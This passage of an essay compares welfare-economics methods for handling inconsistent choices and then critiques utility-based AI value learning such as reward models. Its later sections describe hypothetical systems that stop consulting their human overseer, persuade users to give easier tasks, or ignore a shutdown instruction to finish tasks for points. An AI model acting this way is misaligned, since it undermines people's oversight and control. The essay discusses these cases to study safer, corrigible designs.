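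A better experiment would give everyone the same arguments and experiences in different orders, over months, and let them leave some options unranked at the end. If people who started with similar values reached the same complete ranking whatever the order, that would support the hopeful view, at least for the choices tested. If the order made a lasting difference, a defender of that view could still say that one order was the right way to reflect, but that would be a claim about how people ought to form their values, which the experiment could not establish.

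## How welfare economics handles inconsistent choices

Governments have to choose policies before people have finished reflecting on their values. Economists who advise them usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies the preferences people reveal in their choices. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, bases this practice on three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own wellbeing, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide our choices. Suppose a policy would lead someone to eat a salad for lunch instead of a sandwich. If the premises hold, an economist can tell whether this would make the person better off by finding out which lunch they would choose.

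When a person's choices are consistent, an economist can measure the person's welfare with the utility function that fits those choices. This goes beyond saying that the person chooses as if maximizing that function, and it works only if the premises are true.

Choices that change with the context block this step, because they support more than one function. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. The experimenters gave other students the mug and then offered to buy it back, and the median valuation in this group was $7.12. Already having the mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but an economist can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

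In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the delivery time was the same. Again, the two sets of choices conflict, and the data don't show which is better for the workers.

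### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists still want a single function, so they try to recover the purified preferences a person would have without errors of reasoning. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control often lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director can't avoid influencing them, since something has to go at the front. Thaler and Sunstein think the director should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", which means working out what they would choose without these limits.

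Some choices are easy to identify as mistakes. Energy suppliers may sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can reasonably call this a mistake, because we can safely assume that people prefer to pay less for the same energy.

The choice between cake and fruit is a harder case. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect reasoning, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no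 error by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the layout of the counter.

A defender could insist that a perfectly rational person must have a fixed preference between cake and fruit. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one. We could not discover which preference he would invent, and we would have little reason to say that Joe had it all along.

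Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a fallible psychological shell, and they doubt that psychology supports this picture. What catches Joe's attention explains his choice of fruit in the same way as his choice of cake. They make a similar objection to the medical study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, which corrected patients' answers as though the patients had misjudged the probabilities. People who make Allais's choices have just read that a chance is 1 per cent and will say so if asked, so it is hard to find the false belief that the correction removes.

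Infante and colleagues are more sympathetic to economists who simplify their data without claiming to have found anyone's real preferences, which they call regularisation. For example, an economist who studies where unemployed people live has to assign each person one home address, although some have two and others have none. Similarly, a doctor could fit a consistent utility function to a patient's conflicting answers because a decision is urgent. This is a more honest use of a utility function, but it doesn't justify the doctor in saying that the patient was wrong.

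### Joe in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defended purification in a 2012 book, agreed that people have no inner rational agent but denied that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these ordinary facts that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would be better off with the fruit.

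Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* by filling in the rest of Joe's outlook. He values his health but also small pleasures, and he thinks life should have room for spontaneity as well as resolve. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he weighs all this up and takes the cake, but when he later looks at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it up differently and regrets the cake. If he had left his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Hausman has to assume that Joe reasons correctly at the mirror and incorrectly at the counter. If we asked Joe which of the two is his true self, his answer might depend on where we asked him.

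The reply is convincing for this version of Joe, but less so for someone who regrets every binge, even while hungry and looking at a cake. If a person gives the same verdict in every context, we can use that verdict without deciding which context is best.

Another defence of purification treats consistency as a standard for judging preferences, not as a hidden mechanism that produces them. It therefore doesn't require Joe to have an inner "Econ", Thaler and Sunstein's term for an imaginary, perfectly rational person. Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, but who otherwise differs from the real Joe as little as possible. How the imaginary Joe came to have these preferences doesn't matter, much as we can check that accounts balance without knowing how the bookkeeper did the sums.

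Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to choose the cake. He could become consistent by deciding to have the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Each solution changes one intention, so neither consistent version of Joe is obviously closer to the real one. Defenders can choose between them by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, not as what makes it good. They can then use other evidence, such as the common experience that health is usually good for people, which favours the fruit. If Joe's attitudes had been consistent all along and he had still preferred cake, his preference would normally outweigh this generalisation.

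This avoids the psychological objection, but it doesn't guarantee a utility function. If Joe thinks that an occasional slice of cake won't ruin his health, his attitudes may not conflict, and the imaginary Joe may be just as unable to rank cake and fruit. To insist on a ranking, a defender would have to show that rationality requires completeness, and the money pump arguments leave that in doubt. Using the general value of health to break ties also assumes a view about what is good for people, so this kind of purification isn't neutral between ways of valuing things.

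### Three values behind the dispute

More data about Joe may not settle the dispute, because economists can disagree about how welfare should depend on choices. In this debate, a context is anything that affects a person's choice but the theorist considers irrelevant to their welfare, such as the position of food on a counter. Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgement, and the person may disagree with the theorist. For example, a theorist might think voters should care whether a politician manipulates social media, while a voter considers it an acceptable campaign tactic.

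Three values can connect choices to welfare:

- Normative individualism bases welfare on the person's own choices. One option can be better for them than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context. If they would choose it in every context, it must be better.
- Normative context-independence requires the person's welfare ranking to be the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty requires the welfare ranking in each context to match what the person chooses in that context.

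If Joe took the fruit wherever it was placed, these values would not conflict. By normative individualism, the fruit would be better for him in every context. His welfare ranking would then be the same everywhere and would always match his choices, so the other two values would hold as well. Standard welfare economics assumes that everyone chooses this consistently.

The real Joe takes whatever is at the front, and the values come apart:

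| Value | Better for Joe when the cake is at the front | Better for Joe when the fruit is at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer sovereignty | Cake | Fruit |
| Context-independence, if taking the fruit is a mistake | Cake | Cake |
| Context-independence, if taking the cake is a mistake | Fruit | Fruit |

All three rows satisfy normative individualism, because Joe chooses each food in one of the contexts. Only the top row satisfies consumer sovereignty, and only the other two satisfy context-independence. An economist therefore has to choose between these last two values before working out Joe's welfare. If the economist chooses context-independence, they also need a theory of error to say which of Joe's choices was the mistake.

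The values also lead to different advice. An economist who thinks taking the cake is a mistake will tell the director to put the fruit at the front, but one who accepts consumer sovereignty has no reason to prefer either layout for Joe's sake, because with each layout Joe takes what is better for him in that context.

Normative individualism permits a lot, but it rules out some corrections. Bernheim imagines an economist who notices that a man never orders salad and suggests that he really prefers it but that habit stops him from ordering it. If no situation would ever lead the man to choose salad, Bernheim rejects the idea that he would be better off with it. Economists who purify preferences usually say they respect people's own judgements, and correcting this man would contradict that.

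### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, leave cake and fruit unranked rather than choose between Joe's two responses. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe never takes a stale sandwich when he could have cake or fruit, both count as better for him than the sandwich.

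In the 2016 version of this method, economists first set aside choices that are clearly mistakes. Bernheim's example is an American in London who looks left, steps into the road and doesn't see the bus coming from the right. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options despite having the information needed to understand them, and would have chosen differently if they had understood. Many economists instead define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with the person's true preferences, which is circular because they infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes.

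An economist can test for both. Suppose someone can buy a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days, or a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two pay almost the same. If the person would pay much less for the investment, and fails a test on compound interest, the economist can ignore what they would pay for the investment and use what they would pay for the promise. The failed test is important because, without it, the two descriptions might have drawn the person's attention to different things they care about.

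Bernheim then proves that only Bernheim and Rangel's way of ranking the options meets three requirements. The ranking must contain no cycles. It must put x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. And it must never imply that a choice the economist has already decided to respect was a mistake. Another ranking might put x above y even though the person once chose y when x was available. It would then break the third requirement, because it would imply that this choice was a mistake.

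The method can also put a range on what something is worth. If a football fan would sell two tickets for $50 in some contexts but hold out for $60 in others, using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him.

The drawback is that a single contrary choice can remove a ranking, so the method tends to rank fewer options as economists observe more choices. Bernheim replies that admitting ambiguity is better than inventing an answer, and that the ambiguity is sometimes small. He and two colleagues studied default contribution rates in American workplace pensions. Workers behave as though opting out of the default is very costly, and economists disagree about whether to count this cost in full. But the workers who opt out behave as though it costs them relatively little, so counting their costs in full rather than heavily discounting them made little difference to which default was best.

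### Thoma's permissible trade-offs

Sugden objects that Bernheim and Rangel still purify preferences. He asks why, if Joe's choices depend on the context, only the choices that don't should count towards his welfare. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) offers an answer that doesn't rely on an inner rational agent.

Thoma accepts much of the case against purification. If purified preferences already exist in people's minds, then everyone who makes Allais's choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If purified preferences are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't make reading worthless to the rest of us.

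Her alternative is to base welfare on people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste and healthiness. Joe's desires may be too vague to fix an exact rate for trading taste against health. In that case, each of his choices reflects one permissible trade-off, and the layout of the counter affects only which one he uses. If he chooses the same option in every context, that suggests it is better on all permissible trade-offs. This is much like a multi-utility representation, with one utility function for each permissible trade-off.

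Agreement between contexts matters, but it is weak evidence if the contexts are too similar. If every cafeteria Joe visits puts the cake at the front, he will always take the cake, and the method will rank it above the fruit. Thoma acknowledges that overruling people's mistakes about how to get what they want is paternalistic, though less so than overruling what they want.

### Sugden's opportunity criterion

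Sugden proposes ranking sets of options instead of ranking cake against fruit. By his opportunity criterion, a person is better off whenever they gain an option and lose none. Adding fruit to a counter that sold only cake therefore makes Joe better off, whichever he then chooses. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, not to a planner who looks after them. Infante and colleagues suggest that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want public officials to respect those choices.

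The proposal keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up context-independence, so applying it doesn't require judging anyone's choice to be a mistake. This makes it hard to apply to people who agree that their own choices are mistakes. A smoker might welcome a ban on cigarettes, but the criterion would count the ban as a loss of opportunity. Without some idea of error, it is also difficult to say when marketing becomes manipulation. Most people don't object to a baker who puts the best cakes in the window, but they might object to a supermarket that pumps in scents to make shoppers hungry. The criterion also can't be used to decide whether Joe is better off with a counter that sells only cake or one that sells only fruit, because neither counter offers everything the other does.

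Thoma argues the failure of purification doesn't force economists to go this far, since Bernheim and Rangel's method survives the same criticisms. Their method gives a planner more guidance, but the opportunity criterion may still appeal to someone who thinks planners shouldn't judge Joe's lunch at all.

### Asking people which choices they stand by

In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira (2022) proposes letting people decide which of their own choices should count. On Monday, say, Norah chooses an apple over a Snickers bar for the following Monday. That day, she is allowed to choose again and takes the Snickers. Bernheim and Rangel's method, if it excludes neither choice, leaves the snacks unranked. Some economists count only choices made after careful thought and would probably favour the apple, because people tend to choose food more impulsively when they can eat it at once.

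Ferreira would ask Norah, at the time of the evaluation, whether she would want to make each choice again. The ones she would want to make again are her confirmed choices. If she confirms the Snickers but not the apple, the Snickers is better for her at that time, even if she chose it on impulse.

This method handles changes of mind well. If Norah used to order pork chops but now orders vegetables because she objects to animal suffering, her old orders no longer count. It also allows for caution. If she has smoked for years but says she would like to stop, her choices conflict with what she says, so Ferreira draws no conclusion about whether smoking is better for her. A government could still offer free help to smokers who want to quit, without banning cigarettes for those who don't.

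When people are asked whether they stand by a choice, their answers may also depend on the context. Joe might confirm his choice of cake in the cafeteria and reject it in front of the mirror. Ferreira recommends asking under favourable conditions, with good information, time to reflect and several wordings of the question. That should remove some accidental influences, but somebody has to decide which conditions are favourable, and Joe's view on that might also differ between the cafeteria and the mirror.

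A related proposal, consumer autonomy, weakens consumer sovereignty: economists would no longer automatically defer to choices that people make under influences they don't know about. Joe may not realise that he takes whatever is at the front. The economist's job would then be to tell him, not to guess what he would otherwise have chosen. If he doesn't mind and carries on, there is much less reason to correct him. But the person has to accept the influence as well as know about it, since a smoker can understand a craving and still wish to be free of it.

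### Which methods need a utility function?

Purification needs a single consistent ranking, so it has to fill Joe's gap between cake and fruit. Regularisation also produces a utility function, but treats it as a working assumption. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross do something similar when they estimate a person's attitude to risk from simple laboratory choices and use the estimate to judge which insurance the person should buy. They are open about the economist's part in choosing the function, and they imagine the economist advising a client who has asked for help, and whose consent gives the adviser a permission that the cafeteria director lacks.

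Daniel Kahneman's measure of experienced utility also gives each option a number, but the number represents moment-to-moment pleasure and pain, not preference. It may therefore conflict with what the person chooses and with how they judge their own life. Someone has to decide how to add up the moments and whether a fond memory of a miserable holiday should count.

The other methods don't need a utility function. According to the abstract of *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel's approach defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Thoma's trade-offs can stay vague, confirmed choices can leave options unranked, and the opportunity criterion doesn't refer to preferences.

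Cost-benefit analysts compare benefits with costs in money, but they can often do this with a range of values instead of a utility function. Suppose a new bus route is worth between $200 and $300 a year to a commuter, depending on the context. The route is worth running if it costs $150 a year per commuter, but not if it costs $400. The analyst needs a more exact figure only if the cost falls between $200 and $300. Choosing that figure would be a value judgement, like choosing the weight in Burone and Decancq's wellbeing scores.

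## How AI value learning builds the assumption in

The usual methods of teaching an AI system what people want give every option a single number, whereas a cost-benefit analyst can leave the value of a bus route as a range. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, developers show a person two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many of these answers to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly.

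This procedure assumes completeness twice. Raters usually have to pick one reply, so they can't report a preferential gap. The reward model then gives each reply a real number, so it ranks every pair. The scores are also transitive, even if the raters' preferences are not.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The most common one, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are more likely to pick an option the higher its utility. For two replies, A and B:

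odds of picking A over B = e^(β × (utility of A − utility of B))

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks the reply with the higher utility. If β is 1 and A's utility is 2 points higher than B's, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the person picks A 88 per cent of the time. If the utilities are equal, they pick each reply half the time. Developers apply the rule in reverse to find the utilities that best explain people's choices.

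Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how long he has to live, and a rater compares a frank reply with a gentle one. She cares about both honesty and comfort and can't rank the replies, but she has to pick one. If we asked her 100 times, she might pick each reply 50 times. Even odds imply equal utilities, so the reward model gives the replies the same score, as though she were indifferent.

The small-improvement test shows that she isn't. Suppose an editor fixes a clumsy sentence in the frank reply, and the rater makes 100 choices between each pair:

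| Comparison | Her choices | What the best-fitting scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Edited frank reply over original frank reply | 98 | 81 |
| Edited frank reply over gentle reply | 52 | 69 |
| Gentle reply over original frank reply | 50 | 67 |

No set of scores can match her choices. If the gentle reply and the original frank one had equal scores, the edited reply would have to beat both equally often. With β set to 1, the best-fitting scores are about −0.7 for the original frank reply, 0 for the gentle one and 0.8 for the edited one. These scores put the gentle reply clearly above one frank reply and clearly below the other, although her choices were almost evenly split in both comparisons. A real reward model learns from many other comparisons too, but it can't reproduce all three rows as long as it gives each reply one score.

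These scores also measure something different from the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern built from gambles. If two replies are identical except for one clumsy sentence, nearly everyone would prefer the reply without it. The rule therefore implies a large difference in utility, even if nobody cares much about the sentence. Training a chatbot to get the highest average score then treats removing the sentence as a large improvement.

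If developers ask 100 raters once each instead of one rater 100 times, an even split is even harder to interpret. The raters might all be indifferent, they might all be torn, or half might firmly prefer one reply and half the other. The replies get equal scores in all three cases, but the right response differs. Either reply will do if the raters are indifferent, but if they are torn, the chatbot might ask the patient how much he wants to know.

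### How a forced choice can look like a mistake

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a torn person to choose can make her look irrational, and argue that this could make AI systems less safe. They study the assistance game, in which an AI system tries to do what a person wants without being told what that is. The system can take a proposed action, do nothing, or ask the person, who may veto the action.

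If the person never makes mistakes and asking has no downside of its own, asking is always at least as good as the alternatives, because she will veto only actions that would leave her worse off. If she does make mistakes, she might veto something she would have liked. A system that is certain what she wants then does best never to ask, because asking can only make the outcome worse.

Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a rater has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time. Say a frank reply scores 9 for honesty and 3 for comfort, and a gentle reply scores 4 and 8. The rater prefers the frank reply whenever her weight on honesty is above 0.5. If that weight varies between 0.4 and 0.6, she will sometimes reverse her choice, though she would never do so if one reply were better on both counts. But a system that assumes she has one utility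 function will treat the reversals as errors and her as unreliable. If it is also certain what she wants, it will stop consulting her.

The proof depends on how people choose when they are torn. Someone who is torn but always picks the gentle reply out of habit would look perfectly consistent, so the system would learn a preference she doesn't have. The conclusion about avoiding supervision also requires that the system treat its estimate as certain. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned from 30 noisy comparisons, and asking was never the best option for a system that ignored its own uncertainty. For systems that represent their uncertainty, whether asking is best depends on the case. The result therefore doesn't fully support their claim that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start".

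In their model, the apparent errors occur mostly in choices where the person's values conflict, so developers could look for that pattern. But people also make genuine mistakes more often when a choice involves many trade-offs. Letting the rater say that she can't choose would be more informative.

### How alignment researchers treat values

Researchers could use these methods without believing that human values really are utility functions. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers to look for the beliefs behind the methods. They started from four influential papers on alignment, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and sorted them by number of citations. They then discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of five annotators read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it.

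They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values. They also judged that 87 per cent use utility maximisation, 90 per cent treat values as measurable and 91 per cent don't specify whose values they mean.

The 87 per cent is partly a result of which papers Smart and colleagues started with. As they acknowledge, several of these helped to establish learning from human feedback, which involves maximising a reward. The annotators also found some questions hard to answer. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but most of these papers probably don't define values.

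Leaving "human values" undefined is sometimes harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports aligning a language model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the researchers and their labellers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". This modest claim about choices needs no theory of values. A developer who advertises the same model as aligned with human values is making a much larger claim.

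Smart and colleagues also discuss a finding that the preferences of more capable language models increasingly fit a utility function. They ask why this is surprising, since developers train such models to maximise a score. In any case, the finding is evidence about the models, not about the people who rated their replies.

### Evaluate, weigh, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind these methods "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

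- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
- Aligning an AI system with one person means making it satisfy that person's preferences.
- Aligning an AI system with many people means making it satisfy their combined preferences.

Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these, though a developer could accept the first without the others.

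Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages instead. For example, someone might be deciding whether to leave a democracy where she may fall into poverty for a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates the countries separately for freedom and security. She then tries to weigh these values against each other in her present circumstances, which may or may not produce an overall ranking. Finally, she decides, using whatever ranking she has. She might clearly favour security if she has young children, but otherwise she might have a preferential gap and still have to stay or go. People need not go through all three stages every time, since they may have learned habits that let them skip some.

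A defender could reply that a utility function can take freedom and security as inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this helps, but object that the function would still rank the countries in every case and wouldn't explain why she made the trade-off she did. They also doubt that a program can detect values directly as features of an option. To judge whether a reply was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the person was trying to do.

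Reward functions are even more limited, because they usually score each moment separately and add up the scores. This makes it hard to represent the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier, unless the description of each later moment includes the promise.

The three-stage model is more realistic but harder to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system can't separate a person's goals from their planner using behaviour alone, and here it would also have to separate evaluating from weighing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" as further evidence. So far this is an untested research proposal.

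### Four principles that no ranking satisfies

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against utility functions from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. He thinks the problem already matters for systems that help to allocate doctors' time or money. One of his examples, a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations like these, where 100 is an excellent life and 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living:

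| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 1,000 and another 1,000,000 | 101 and 1 |
| Large | 1,001,000 | 2 |
| Improved large | 1,001,000 | 3 |

Each of four plausible principles compares two of them:

- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. So Mixed is at least as good as Small.
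- Equality and gains for enough badly off people can outweigh losses to a few well-off people. So Large is at least as good as Mixed (if a million people aren't enough, we can add more).
- If two populations are the same size and perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better. So Improved large is better than Large.
- Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. So Small is at least as good as Improved large.

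These comparisons form a circle, so no utility function can respect all four principles. Learning the function from people doesn't solve this, because raters who accept all four principles will give answers that also form a circle. The reward model's scores will then violate at least one principle, without anyone having decided which.

Eckersley suggests leaving some of the comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because if a system left open only whether Small is as good as Improved large, the other three comparisons would still imply, by transitivity, that Improved large is better. A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

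The theorem concerns moral principles rather than any particular person's preferences. Some philosophers reject one of the principles, which allows them to rank all four populations. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build one side of the dispute into a powerful system while people disagree so much. That answer is also a value judgement, but about who should settle the dispute rather than which population is best.

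### The case for a coherent compromise

A defender of utility functions can reply that no system could satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway. Suppose a travel assistant has to book a holiday for Francene, whose preferences form a circle. Whichever city it books, she would rather go somewhere else. Booking nothing would leave her without a holiday, so the assistant has to act on something, and a consistent approximation to her preferences seems a reasonable compromise.

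Utility functions are also practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a complete list of someone's comparisons would take an enormous amount of space and give little guidance about new options, whereas a well-designed utility function is compact. They also accept that people are often willing to trade off their values within a narrow task. For instance, a driver planning a route may be happy to say how many minutes a toll road must save to be worth the toll.

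Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls the idea that values take the form of a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". But Spizzirri also argues that keeping several values separate only postpones weighing them, which inadvertently helps the case for a utility function. A system that moderates online posts could score free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy separately, but it must eventually leave each post up or take it down. To decide, it has to use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

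This is a good argument for acting on a compromise, but a weaker one for recording the compromise as what the person values. Francene's preferences conflict, so a system can't satisfy them all. The rater who was torn between the frank and gentle replies has no such conflict, and the chatbot can send either reply without anyone scoring one above the other. Recording a preference matters when a system acts many times. If the frank reply scores even slightly higher, a system that simply maximises the score will send it to every patient, although the rater chose each reply half the time. Developers often limit how far training can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect but still leaves no record that the rater ranked neither reply above the other.

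Spizzirri also overstates the charge that this assumption is a value judgement. Spizzirri argues from Isaiah Berlin's pluralism that no utility function fits human values completely. If so, the assumption is false as a description, but like other idealisations it becomes a norm only when someone uses it to overrule people.

### Partial rankings and absolute priorities

The most direct alternative is to use a separate score for each value, called a multi-utility representation, which can represent the rater's gap. Benavoli and colleagues show that a program can learn such scores if people may select more than one option. In one simulation, it recovered the general shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices. Allowing gaps also restores part of their result about supervision, that no alternative is better than asking the person if she makes no mistakes.

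Learning several functions is harder than learning one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect a system that does so to ask for help more often. Eckersley lists other responses for a system that can't rank its options, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, but admits that none is ideal. Developers who add a "can't choose" button would also have to distinguish options people can't compare from options that are merely hard to compare.

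Partial rankings still involve value judgements, because somebody has to decide which values get a score. If the developer leaves out comfort, the frank reply ranks higher. If they add brevity, style and a dozen other qualities, almost no reply will beat another on every score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think gaps in an AI system's own preferences could be useful. A system that values success at every task might prefer to be given easy tasks, and so have a reason to persuade its user to ask for them. It would not have this reason if it had no preference between situations in which it is given different instructions. They say it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

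Absolute priorities represent values that should never give way to others. Benavoli and colleagues use them to make an AI system obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose a designer awards 100 points for obeying and 10 for each completed task. If 11 tasks remain, the system scores more by ignoring the instruction and finishing them, which earns 110 points. Any finite bonus for obeying fails if there are enough tasks. With an infinite bonus, a system that obeys would have no reason to do its work well, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 1. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ordering, which compares actions on obedience first, and on usefulness only if they tie on obedience.

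This works less well when the first priority concerns uncertain outcomes, since a robot whose first rule was not to kill anyone might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. That seems right for a shutdown button, but less so for a chatbot that has to work out whether "that's enough for now" means stop. The designers have made an explicit value judgement that human control comes before anything the system could achieve.

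### Parity and thick models of value

Ruth Chang wants AI designers to allow for parity, her fourth way for two options to compare. She argues in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that ethics, law and economics all wrongly leave it out. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports a further objection, that designers pursue values through proxies that aren't themselves values. For example, a hospital that wants good care might train a system to reduce waiting times. Chang would have the system process facts about value directly, such as whether a patient's treatment was kind. But people would have to make value judgements to supply those facts.

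Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) identify two difficulties that parity creates for robots. The first is that parity isn't transitive. The original frank reply may be on a par with the gentle one, and the gentle one with the edited frank reply, even though the edited reply is better than the original. A robot therefore can't work out some comparisons from others. Preferential gaps aren't transitive either, so this is a problem for partial rankings in general. The second difficulty is more specific to Chang's view that people can resolve hard choices by committing to an option. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a fully autonomous robot can't do this. It would have to hand the choice to a person, and somebody would have to decide whether that should be the patient, the doctor or the hospital manager.

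In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Developers can avoid numbers by writing values in ordinary language, such as instructing a chatbot to be helpful, but such instructions are vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

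They propose using what they call thick models of value, which include some account of what counts as a value and how values justify choices. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The researchers record what people think the chatbot should pay attention to, such as whether its words are compassionate, rather than whether they favour abortion. People who disagree about abortion may well agree on what the chatbot should pay attention to.

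Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and that they have to "take a stance" on how to structure values. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without dictating what they say. The comparison slightly understates the restriction, because their approach also excludes some of what people might say. They treat "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological blanket statement, not a value. For some believers, it may be the value that explains all their others, and using a model that accepted only "compassion" would mean overriding their own account of what they value.
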